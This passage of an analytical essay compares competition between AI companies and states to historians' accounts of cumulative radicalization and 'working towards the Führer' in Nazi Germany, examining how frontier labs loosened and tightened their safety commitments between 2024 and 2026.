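- Some other country is racing or probably will.

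If all four are true, holding back looks reckless. In Katzke and Futerman's example of how such a state might reason, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it will build. But if it thought the chance of China building it was only 5%, it would hold back, with the same values and the same technology.

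Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This is the strongest argument for racing, and it fits the models in which close rivals take the most risks.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China doesn't attack first and if the American government uses its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Timing is also a problem, because a country has to race to build its lead, and its rival will see the racing long before it sees any restraint.

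### The case against

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all others, its rivals have reason to attack before that country builds it. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, and people are most likely to lose control of AI when it is improving fast. Even if the United States won and kept control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over everyone else, including other Americans.

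The argument is persuasive against anyone who expects total victory, but much less so against a government that wants ordinary economic and military advantages, and much of American policy can be read that way. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that really wants "global AI dominance" may prefer racing while its rival holds back to joint restraint, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma.

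Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore try to show that the payoffs themselves are different from what supporters of racing think. They revise them in steps, and each set of payoffs implies how confident a state must be in its rival before it should hold back:

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
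| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even certainty gives only a tie |
| Cooperation has its own benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above one third |

The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers, as the paper acknowledges. The table shows that the dangers of a joint race, which take up much of the paper, do not change the game on their own. The paper's doubts about domination are sensible, since spies could steal a leading model or saboteurs could damage the data centres, but these doubts only produce a tie. The result depends on the cooperation in the last step, and the paper leaves open how likely that is.

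They could have made a stronger case, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so its payoff should probably be lower still. If that payoff fell from 3 to 2 in the third row, a state would need only 50% confidence to hold back, even without extra benefits from cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. They do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. On their view, the fourth assumption could become true because people acted on it, as happened with the missile gap. This possibility is the best reason to be careful about claims that China is already racing. However, the academic case rests on a fairly small group of writers. Dung co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, and two of those rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for much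 of their evidence about China.

### Ferguson and the Cold War

Ferguson compares the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China's fear of falling behind is rational, and that Xi might reasonably expect an American cyberattack before China finishes its military build-up. The parallel is loose, because the Soviet Union had no bomb then, while China has many competitive AI models. Ferguson himself cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

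Ferguson is most worried about Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. He suggests that China could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. He thinks Xi might not wait, both because of the "paranoid psychology" he attributes to any Marxist-Leninist leader and because the risk of an American attack on China grows the longer China delays. The second reason would apply to almost any leader in Beijing who shared Ferguson's view of the danger, so his argument barely depends on the first.

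He also thinks that reports from the war in Iran almost certainly exaggerated how much AI had helped American forces, but frightened America's adversaries anyway. Exaggeration had similar effects in 1957, when Khrushchev boasted about his own missiles, but much of the talk about AI comes from American companies and officials who want support at home.

Ferguson proposes an early détente that includes arms control for AI. He argues that China needs an agreement now because being behind makes it vulnerable. But he acknowledges that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. If China's leaders reason the same way, they will wait until China has nearly caught up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the temptation to race is strongest at that point.

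## Cumulative radicalization, or how rivals push each other further

Distrust can start a race, but it doesn't explain why competitors would behave worse and worse once it is under way. Mommsen proposed the idea of cumulative radicalization to explain how this happened among the agencies of the Nazi state. Mommsen's most concise statement of the idea is an encyclopedia article from the mid-1970s, according to Jones (2018) in *Hans Mommsen (1930–2015)*. Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, describes forces inside the regime that kept pushing one another into more radical measures and could not contemplate retreat. The inability to retreat matters most because rivals push each other in most governments and markets, but something usually makes them stop.

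### How the process worked

Mommsen explained much of the process to Gordon, Morris Reich and Goldberg (1997), in *An Interview With Prof. Hans Mommsen*. It has roughly four steps:

1. Agencies had overlapping powers and no cabinet or council in which to settle disputes. Rival leaders each cited whichever of Hitler's orders suited them.
2. A leader could gain by proposing a harsher measure. As Browning points out, nobody could outbid a rival with a more moderate one.
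3. Policies failed, often because of problems the Nazis had made themselves. Officials treated each failure as an emergency and had fewer alternatives left.
4. The next proposal started from wherever the last one had ended.

The regime also kept adding competing agencies. Mommsen (2012), in *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, argues that these agencies made the government more efficient in the short term but gradually destroyed its unity.

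Mommsen also explained why the pressure fell so heavily on Jews. Party radicals had lost influence over most other areas of policy, where established interests could block them. Almost nobody in power defended the Jews, so the radicals could go further against them than in any other area. Mommsen still saw hatred as a cause alongside rivalry, and told Gordon and colleagues that Hitler's hatred of Jews underlay the whole escalation.

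The aftermath of the November 1938 pogrom is an example. The party wanted Jewish businesses to fund its local branches, Göring wanted foreign currency for raw materials, and Himmler and Heydrich wanted faster emigration. None of them got everything. The party made little money, and Heydrich gained authority over Jewish policy but not the ghettos and yellow star he had asked for. But they could all agree to exclude Jews completely from the economy, and that settled their quarrel. It also hindered the emigration Himmler and Heydrich wanted, because other countries increasingly demanded that immigrants bring money.

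### The failed deportation plans

Between 1939 and 1941 the Nazis made a series of plans to deport Jews, and often Poles as well. The plans grew much faster than the regime's ability to carry them out:

| Plan | What the Nazis intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nisko, October 1939 | A Jewish "reservation" near Lublin | Three transports arrived before the SS gave up |
| Himmler's plan, autumn 1939 | To expel 7.5 million Poles and 500,000 Jews from annexed western Poland | The SS had deported about 286,000 people by January 1941 |
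| Madagascar, summer 1940 | To ship about 4 million Jews overseas | Nothing, because Britain kept control of the sea |
| Heydrich's plan, January 1941 | To deport 831,000 people within a year, 238,500 of them by May | About 25,000 people had gone by the end of March |

The first plan began fairly low in the hierarchy. According to Yad Vashem's *Nisko and Lublin Plan*, Adolf Eichmann and another SS officer, Franz Stahlecker, started it, and SS leaders accepted it only near the end of the year. By then Eichmann had already sent his transports. Holocaust.cz's *The territorial solution to the Jewish question* reports that guards drove some of the prisoners towards the Soviet border and that others returned home when the camp closed in April 1940.

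The later plans ran into opposition from other Nazis. *The Origins of the Final Solution* (Browning, 2004) describes a meeting in Hitler's apartment in October 1940. Hans Frank, who ruled the occupied part of Poland called the General Government, boasted that he had sealed the Jews of Warsaw into a ghetto. Baldur von Schirach, the party chief in Vienna, immediately said that Frank must take 50,000 of his Jews. The party chief of East Prussia said that Frank must take people from his own territory too. Frank protested. Hitler made no explicit decision at the meeting, but in December he approved the deportation of Vienna's remaining 60,000 Jews because the city was short of housing.

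The army then needed the railways for the invasion of the Soviet Union, and on 15 March 1941 the SS stopped the deportations. Göring, Frank and the generals all had a moderating effect at times by delaying deportations, but only to help the war effort or to protect their own territory. They could object to a particular destination or date without questioning whether the Jews should be deported.

As a result, each failure left the aim in place and made the problem look larger. In December 1940 Eichmann reported that about 500,000 Jews had emigrated from Germany, Austria and the Czech lands. But the planners now planned to remove 5.8 million, up from 4 million in August, because they had added the Jews of Germany's new allies. In February 1941 Hitler wondered aloud where he could put several million people.

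### The Höppner memorandum

On 16 July 1941 an SS officer in Poznań took the next step when he sent Eichmann a memorandum summarising discussions among officials in the regional governor's office. Yad Vashem's *Unsigned letter sent to Adolf Eichmann* lists it without an author, but historians attribute it to Rolf-Heinz Höppner, who organised expulsions from the region. Its reference line also contains the letters "Hö".

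The officials proposed a camp for 300,000 Jews near the coalfields, which would need fewer guards than the ghettos and reduce the danger of epidemics. In the memorandum, Höppner then warned that there might not be enough food for everyone that winter. He asked whether "the most humane solution" might be to use "some quick-working device" to kill those who could not work (as translated in COJS's *The German "Final Solution," 1941*). He also passed on a proposal to sterilise the women. In his covering letter he admitted that these things sounded "in part fantastic", but thought them feasible.

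All four steps of Mommsen's process are visible here. The officials had expected to deport these people but could not. Germans had crowded them into ghettos and controlled their food, but Höppner described the coming famine almost as if it were a natural event. In 1940, when Frank would not accept old and sick Poles, Höppner had already written that officials must take "other measures" against people they could not transport. Rivalry also played a part. Höppner complained in the memorandum that the official in charge of Łódź wanted to keep its ghetto because it was profitable. The labour ministry paid six marks for each Jewish worker, who cost only 0.80 marks to keep. That profit weakens Höppner's case for an emergency, because the administration could have used it to buy more food.

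Höppner proposed murder on the same day that Hitler told senior Nazis of his "Garden of Eden" in the east, so his proposal cannot have been a response to that meeting. Götz Aly, a German historian, treats the memorandum as evidence that the lowest ranks of the resettlement offices thought up such measures themselves. Although the memorandum is good evidence of where the idea came from, it is much weaker evidence of who decided to act on it, because Höppner was asking for Eichmann's opinion and had no authority to begin the killing.

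The German historian Peter Longerich firmly opposes any account in which subordinates drove the killing. In *The Systematic Character of the National Socialist Policy*, which he wrote as evidence for the libel case that David Irving brought, he argues that the mass murders from summer 1941 followed a common pattern and central commands. He points out that Himmler and Heydrich visited the border area in the first days of the invasion, heard about the shootings there and approved them completely. His argument refutes the idea that the massacres were local and unplanned. It is less effective against Mommsen's cumulative radicalization, which can explain why officials had murderous proposals ready when their superiors wanted them.

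### Why Stalin's Soviet Union was different

Kershaw argues in *Working Towards the Führer* that the Soviet Union did not undergo cumulative radicalization, which would mean that rivalry under a dictator is not enough to produce it. Stalin's government killed on an enormous scale, but by the mid-1930s it had begun a "great retreat" from radicalism towards more conservative social policies. The system survived Stalin's death and settled into static repression.

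Kershaw gives several reasons for the difference. Stalin chaired the important committees, constantly sent out instructions and tried to concentrate decisions in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Hitler did very little of this. Soviet aims were also more limited. Officials could tell when a goal such as building a steelworks had been met, but the Nazi goal of racial purity had no clear end point. Communist doctrine also existed independently of Stalin, whereas Nazi doctrine was whatever Hitler stood for.

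The purges of 1937 and 1938 complicate this contrast. Regional officials asked Moscow for permission to exceed their quotas of arrests and executions, which looks a lot like competitive bidding. But Stalin's leadership called off the mass operations in November 1938, and they stopped. Rivals could evidently push each other further in the Soviet Union too, but the leadership was able and willing to end the escalation.

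Kershaw calls his own grasp of the Soviet research imperfect, and a comparison of two countries cannot show which difference mattered most. Still, it suggests two conditions to look for elsewhere besides rivalry: a goal with no natural end and the lack of anyone able to stop the escalation. The AI race between countries meets both to some degree. But within each country, a government could restrain its own companies, so the companies are not quite in the position of Hitler's subordinates.

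### What the process would look like in AI companies

Among AI companies, the counterpart of a harsher proposal is a weaker safeguard or a riskier release. The comparison concerns only how one rival's move leads to another's, not the aims of the companies or the kind of harm they might do. Three things together would show the process at work:

- A company weakens a safeguard because of what a rival has done or might do.
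- Other companies then treat the weaker standard as normal.
- Nobody restores the old standard when the pressure eases.

Cumulative radicalization would be absent if companies copied one another's precautions as readily as their products, regularly reversed their concessions, or dropped only precautions that had proved useless. A company that cut its testing just to save money would be behaving badly, but that would not be cumulative radicalization.

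The companies' policies changed as follows:

| Date | Company | What it loosened | What it tightened or kept | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | It would acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Its own addition to the risk would be small |
| February 2025 | Google | It dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons | It published stricter security guidance for frontier models | Global competition for AI leadership |
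| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones | It would announce the change and remain more protective | The risks in the world would have changed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | It narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop | It activated stronger protections for a new model | Caution about what the model could do |
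| February 2026 | Anthropic | It dropped its promise to pause | It added risk reports, outside review and published goals | Competition and the lack of regulation |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing | It paused the general release of new advanced models | Safety measures had to keep up |

### Emergencies and the weapons pledge

AI companies react to one another most visibly when they declare emergencies. Google apparently lowered its standards in response to ChatGPT. In January 2023, soon after the company's "code red" over the rival product, *The New York Times* reported that Google planned a "green lane" to speed products through its fairness and ethics reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

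Three years later the positions were reversed. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 model performed well. He told staff to postpone advertising and several other products and focus on improving ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a new model within two weeks. This is clear evidence of competitive pressure, but such pressure does not always make a company less careful. Altman's instructions delayed ways of making money and did not change a published safety rule.

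Google made its pledge on weapons in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google kept more general promises of human oversight and respect for international law.

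Their explanation was about countries, but Google's commercial rivals had changed their rules first. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through the data company Palantir. By the time Google acted, it was keeping a promise that its main competitors did not make. This fits the fourth step in Mommsen's process quite well. Another explanation is that all four companies were responding to the same customer, the American military, and would have changed their rules even without watching one another.

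### The clauses about rivals

OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, in the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks. Before weakening its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic had included a similar escape clause six months earlier.

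Both clauses rest on the argument that once a rival has released a dangerous system, another one adds little risk. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a would-be terrorist can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot that gives the same instructions may make little difference. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each powerful system that escapes control is a separate danger. Two careless companies could therefore create nearly twice the risk of one.

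The clauses could also let the least careful company cause the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose two companies have safeguards worth 8 out of 10 and a third releases a dangerous system with safeguards worth 3. If the first two each decide to stay one point above the third, they both fall to 4. Such a rule doesn't require them to return to 8 if the third company improves. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

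### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its promises more often than it has publicly explained them in detail, and its record is the best test of whether rivals push each other further. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

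The rule was already flexible by May 2025. That month Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet by excluding some sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later it applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them and its rules did not yet strictly require them.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according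 to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

This is the closest match to Mommsen's process in the sequence, because Anthropic weakened a commitment and named its rivals as the reason. It also treated the failure of regulation as an alternative as a reason to continue. But Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as more transparent and accountable, and the new version did add regular risk reports and outside review. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

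Some readers felt that Anthropic had broken its word. One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, recalled conversations with employees who had never said that the policy depended on other companies adopting one. The commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive". This fairly describes the change to the pause, although the policy had contained an escape clause about rivals since 2024.

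The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mentions updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold can be stricter or looser, so the number of revisions alone is not a sign of radicalization. But frequent changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept a promise.

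### When companies hold back

The best evidence against cumulative radicalization came in November 2026. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The company therefore counted a danger before observing it, the reverse of what one would expect if it were trying to loosen its rules.

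On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had abandoned its promise to pause nine months earlier, but this pause was voluntary. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, whereas in January he had emphasised how hard it was for anyone to resist such a "glittering" prize.

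However, a pause in general release is narrower than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which also covered development. A company can stop selling new models and still use them to build their successors, which is the kind of work the November threshold was about. The pause does sacrifice revenue, but it does not necessarily slow the most dangerous part of the race.

OpenAI also showed restraint in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software. In October it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of its target, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Under Mommsen's process, precautions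 like these should be rare and short-lived because a competitor gains nothing by proposing them, but AI companies can gain from them because customers, governments and employees sometimes reward caution.

The companies' promises have therefore followed Mommsen's pattern more closely than their conduct has. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all weakened written commitments between 2024 and 2026, citing competition or the behaviour of other developers. Over the same period they added protections to the models they released. The race may still not have become safer, because the models also became much more capable and the danger may have grown faster than the safeguards.

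The November pause is an unusually clear test of cumulative radicalization. If a competitor releases a more capable model and Anthropic resumes its own releases without the protections it was waiting for, that would be strong evidence of the process. If Anthropic waits, or its competitors adopt similar pauses, the companies will have gained by proposing restraint, which Hitler's subordinates could not do.

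## How subordinates act on what they think a leader wants

Hitler's subordinates competed for his favour, but he often did not tell them what he wanted. On 21 February 1934 Werner Willikens, a senior official in the Prussian agriculture ministry, spoke about this to agricultural officials from all over Germany. He said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended from above, and that too many people waited for instructions. Everybody had a duty, he said, to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Those who got it wrong would soon notice, and those who got it right would one day receive "sudden legal confirmation" of what they had done.

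Kershaw built his 1993 essay around this speech. He wanted to explain why Nazi policy kept growing more extreme even though Hitler did little of the governing himself. He argued that people throughout the regime acted unprompted on what they believed Hitler wanted, confident that he would approve afterwards.

The speech alone is weak evidence that officials anticipated Hitler's wishes. Kershaw calls it routine, and Willikens was complaining that many officials did not do this. The speech shows that a senior Nazi recommended it, but the case that people did it depends on Kershaw's other examples.

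### Why officials had to guess

Hitler was hard to reach. Hans Lammers, who ran his chancellery, was the only link between him and the government ministries. On 21 October 1938 Lammers begged for an appointment to settle urgent business. He had last given Hitler a detailed report on 4 September. One of Hitler's former adjutants recalled getting decisions on important matters without Hitler asking to see the files. Hitler apparently believed that many problems sorted themselves out if nobody interfered.

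Kershaw attributes this only partly to laziness. He borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, in which people obey a leader because they believe in his heroic mission, regardless of the law or the leader's office. Hitler's mission was national rebirth through racial purity and conquest. Such a leader has to look infallible, which is hard if he settles quarrels between ministries, because some of his decisions will turn out badly. Hitler therefore tended to wait until one side had won. Kershaw finds no deliberate policy of divide and rule behind the resulting disorder.

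In Kershaw's account, Hitler's authority had three functions. It was a unifier, because the idea of national rebirth was vague enough that rival Nazi factions, generals, industrialists and conservative civil servants could all read their own goals into it. It was an activator, because people whose ambitions had been frustrated under the Weimar Republic could now pursue them in Hitler's name. And it was an enabler, because anyone who acted within his broad aims could expect backing from above, however cruel the action.

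Doctors took up these opportunities early. A few weeks before Hitler came to power, the German Doctors' Association proposed a law on voluntary sterilisation. By July 1933 supporters of eugenics had a law that allowed compulsory sterilisation. Hitler later authorised the killing of mentally ill and disabled people in a few lines on his private notepaper, and by mid-1941 the programme had killed more than 70,000 people.

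Kershaw also distinguishes between direct and indirect ways of working towards Hitler. Party officials and SS men did it directly, by setting out to advance his aims. Eichmann rose this way from a menial post to managing the "Final Solution". Other people did it indirectly, furthering the persecution for their own reasons without necessarily caring about it. A shopkeeper might cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry to ruin their business, or someone might denounce a neighbour to the Gestapo to settle a quarrel.

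The indirect form is so broad that it covers almost everyone who cooperated. Kershaw includes officers who wanted a modern army and conservatives who disliked the Nazis but feared communism more. Since this form describes what people's actions led to, whatever they were thinking, evidence about their motives can hardly count against it. The direct form is easier to test, because documents can show whether an official acted without orders in the belief that Hitler would approve.

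### Greiser's proposal to kill the sick

Kershaw's most detailed example is Arthur Greiser, who governed the Warthegau, the largest of three areas of western Poland that Germany annexed in 1939. Kershaw's longer study of the province, *Improvised Genocide?*, gives it a pivotal role in the origins of the Holocaust because some of the first major deportations of Jews began there and the Nazis set up their first big ghetto in Łódź.

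On 1 May 1942 Greiser wrote to Himmler that the killing of about 100,000 Jews in the province would be complete within two to three months. He then suggested using the same squads to kill about 35,000 Poles with incurable, infectious tuberculosis, who he said were infecting Germans. The records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which later tried Nazi doctors, show how others responded:

| 1942 | Who | What they wrote |
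|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Greiser | He could take responsibility for the killings, and wanted "approval in principle" |
| Early May | Himmler's office | The security police would give an opinion, but the final decision would be Hitler's |
| 9 June | The chief of the security police | He had "no scruples", but wanted the killings to attract little attention |
| 27 June | Himmler | He agreed in principle |
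| 18 November | Kurt Blome, a senior Nazi health official | Germany's enemies could use the killings as propaganda, so Hitler should decide; the sick could be isolated instead |
| 21 November | Greiser | He saw no need to ask Hitler again |
| 3 December | Himmler | He dropped the killings and told Greiser to find an area for the sick |

Nobody had ordered Greiser to propose this. He did not consult Hitler because Hitler had told him, in their last conversation about the Jews, to use his own judgement. Greiser was extending a permission to murder Jews to cover another group.

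As Kershaw says, the episode illustrates the licence that Hitler's authority gave to men like Greiser, but Greiser did not get his way. Kershaw allows for this, writing that the regime would back almost any initiative unless it was "inopportune or counter-productive". Blome's letter persuaded Himmler that this one was. Himmler also mentioned that the medical examinations would produce no practical results for six months.

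None of the men in this correspondence argued that killing the sick was wrong. Blome later testified that he wrote his letter to prevent the killings. The judges at the Nuernberg Military Tribunal thought this might be true, because Blome knew that moral objections would do little to sway Hitler or Himmler. If so, an official could still stop a murderous proposal, but only by arguing that it was bad for Germany.

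The episode also departs from Willikens's advice in that Greiser asked for approval before he acted, although he asked Himmler and tried to avoid asking Hitler. For seven months, officials on both sides of the question cited Hitler's authority. Himmler then settled it, apparently without involving Hitler.

### Greiser and Forster

Greiser's rival, Albert Forster, governed the neighbouring province of Danzig-West Prussia. Greiser had spent most of the 1930s in Danzig as Forster's resentful deputy. Hitler now told his governors in the east that he only wanted them to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. According to Mosher, in *‘Germanization’ in Occupied Poland*, he also said he would not ask about their methods. Kershaw writes that this was enough to start "a competition in brutality" between the two men, although Hitler allegedly wanted the opposite.

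They competed by different methods. Greiser expelled Poles in large numbers and segregated those who stayed. Forster also had Jews and Poles murdered, but he reclassified most of the remaining Poles as Germans. Levine (1969), in *Local Authority and the SS State*, cites an official figure that commissions in Forster's province examined 1.2 million people, almost the whole population, and rejected only 300,000. Greiser and Himmler complained to Hitler that Forster was ignoring Nazi racial theory, and Hitler told them to sort it out among themselves. Levine concludes that local leaders could successfully resist even the SS.

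The two provinces come close to a counterfactual test. Both governors served the same leader in the same years, with the same vague goal, but they treated Poles quite differently, so who governed seems to have mattered. However, Nazi officials estimated that Poles made up 61% of the population in Forster's province and about 85% in Greiser's, so Forster may have found it easier to count Poles as Germans.

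In the late 1930s, Greiser tried to distinguish himself from his rival Forster by being more moderate. For example, he did not insist on the immediate removal of Danzig's Jews. This did not help him, and he lost his posts in Danzig in August 1939. In the Warthegau, he set out to be the most zealous governor of all. He seems to have learned from his defeat that the regime rewarded zeal rather than moderation. But Forster could always turn to Hitler for support, so Greiser might have lost whatever policy he had chosen.

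### How this joins the two schools

Kershaw's idea partly supports both the intentionalists and the functionalists. Hitler's aims explain the direction of policy, and officials' competition for his favour explains where so many of the initiatives came from. Without Hitler, these ambitious officials would have had no common aim to compete over. But he saw his chief administrator only every few weeks, so he could not have carried out much of what he wanted if they had all waited for orders.

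Browning describes the process similarly in *Hitler and the Final Solution*, an interview with Laurence Rees. Himmler knew what Hitler was receptive to, brought him a rough idea and got his agreement. Goebbels likewise needed Hitler's consent before he could make German Jews wear a mark. In such cases Hitler was indispensable even though he had not thought of the measure or ordered anyone to propose it.

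Ascherson observes in *Hopping in His Matchbox*, a review of Volker Ullrich's biography of Hitler, that this spreads responsibility to a much wider circle of German officials. It does not make Hitler any less responsible. A leader who leaves others to guess can also take credit for their successes while avoiding blame for their failures. Ascherson mentions that this protected Hitler after outrages such as the pogrom of November 1938, when many Germans told themselves that he could not have intended them and stayed loyal to him while despising his party.

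### The same process without the Nazi state

Take away the Nazi setting, and working towards the leader needs four conditions:

- a goal so exalted and so vague that many different actions can count as serving it
- rewards for people who act without waiting for orders
- formal checks that are too weak to stop them
- leaders who approve the results afterwards

An organisation can meet all four conditions and still do a great deal of good, because the process only leads people to do more of whatever they think the leader wants. The evidence about frontier companies is much weaker than Kershaw's evidence about Nazi officials. It consists mostly of one engineer's recollections, a leaked memo and some public statements.

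AGI fits the idea of an exalted and vague goal quite well. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers disagree deeply about what the term means, and that talking about it creates an "illusion of consensus". This resembles the unifying function in Kershaw's essay, since people who want different things can all believe they are working on AGI. However, their position paper does not measure how the term affects anyone's work.

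The engineer Calvin French-Owen described such a mixture first-hand in *Reflections on OpenAI*, which he wrote three weeks after leaving the company in mid-2025. He compared OpenAI to Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, except that OpenAI's scientists had accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer product and then wanted to sell to businesses and governments as well. Staff had very different goals depending on when they had joined and where they worked, but their everyday targets were specific. People working on the product he helped build measured everything in paid subscriptions.

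Unlike Hitler's mission, the goal of building AGI does not belong to any one leader. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Google can keep working towards it under a different leader. In a race between companies, this shared goal may take the leader's place by giving rivals a common direction. But each company still needs its own leaders to promote people and approve projects.

### Initiative and rewards inside AI companies

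French-Owen's account is also the best evidence that OpenAI rewards initiative. When he arrived in May 2024 and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, although the company had one by the time he left. Small groups started projects "without asking permission", and others joined them if the work looked promising. One manager told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Leaders had mostly earned promotion by having good ideas and carrying them out.

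Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is an example of how this worked. Three or four prototypes were in circulation before the company decided to launch one, a fairly clear case of approval after the fact. A team of about 17 people built the product in seven weeks. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to join them, worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and wrote that nobody needed much direction.

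However, OpenAI had already set itself the goal of launching a coding agent in November 2024, so the staff knew that their leaders wanted one and had to work out only how to build it. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone gave up safety to please a superior. French-Owen thought that OpenAI did more safety work than its critics supposed, most of it on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Fewer people worked on the possibility of AI seeking power or rapidly improving itself.

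French-Owen wrote that researchers chose problems that interested them, and that work they considered boring or already solved would probably not get done. If some safety precautions are dull, a company that relies on initiative may neglect them without anyone deciding to. He did not draw this conclusion himself, and he warned that OpenAI's teams differed too much for there to be a single experience of working there.

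Pay gives staff another reason to want what their leaders want. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, and in October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. An employee with shares who doubts that AGI is possible, or fears it, still gains when the company's value rises. This motive is closer to Kershaw's indirect form, because the employee may not care about the goal at all. But shares don't specifically reward initiative, since they rise just as much for a colleague who only follows instructions. Nobody seems to have measured whether staff with more shares take more risks with safety.

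Google provides the closest parallel to Willikens's speech. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, the co-founder who had come back from retirement to work on its AI, sent a memo to staff working on its Gemini models. He wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google could win if it worked much harder, as Fortune (2025) reported. He recommended coming into the office at least every weekday, although Google's official policy remained three days, and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity.

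Staff were therefore expected in the office three days a week, but Brin, a founder, wanted five. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also been involved in some hiring decisions, so an ambitious employee had good reason to follow his recommendation instead of the rule. Brin also used the memo to criticize safeguards, complaining that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and saying that the company should trust its users and stop building "nanny products".

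A researcher could reasonably take Brin's memo as encouragement to loosen a filter. It is unknown whether anyone did, so the memo shows only that one condition existed for subordinates to act on what they thought he wanted. Some filters should also be removed because they block harmless requests. Brin stated his wishes more plainly than Hitler usually did, so his staff had less to guess.

The Uber crash of 2018 is a better example of harm, though it comes from self-driving cars. Engineers who hoped to impress the chief executive apparently switched off the brake without any request from him. He presumably also wanted to avoid a death, but they did not act on that wish.

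### Investors and suppliers

Chipmakers, cloud companies and investors also help to bring AGI closer, often for their own reasons. French-Owen wrote that nearly every other cost at OpenAI was negligible compared with the cost of its processors. Processing for one minor feature of Codex cost as much as processing for all the systems at Segment, the software company where he had worked before. A firm that sells processors to several competing AI companies profits whoever wins the race, whether or not it believes in AGI.

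In Kershaw's terms these firms are working indirectly towards the goal, but the description adds little because ordinary commercial interest explains what they do. They sign contracts and get paid, and they don't have to anticipate anyone's wishes. The idea is more useful when a supplier goes beyond its contract, for example by offering a company more credit than it asked for so that the company can expand faster. Even then, the supplier may only be hoping for future orders.

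### Where the comparison fails

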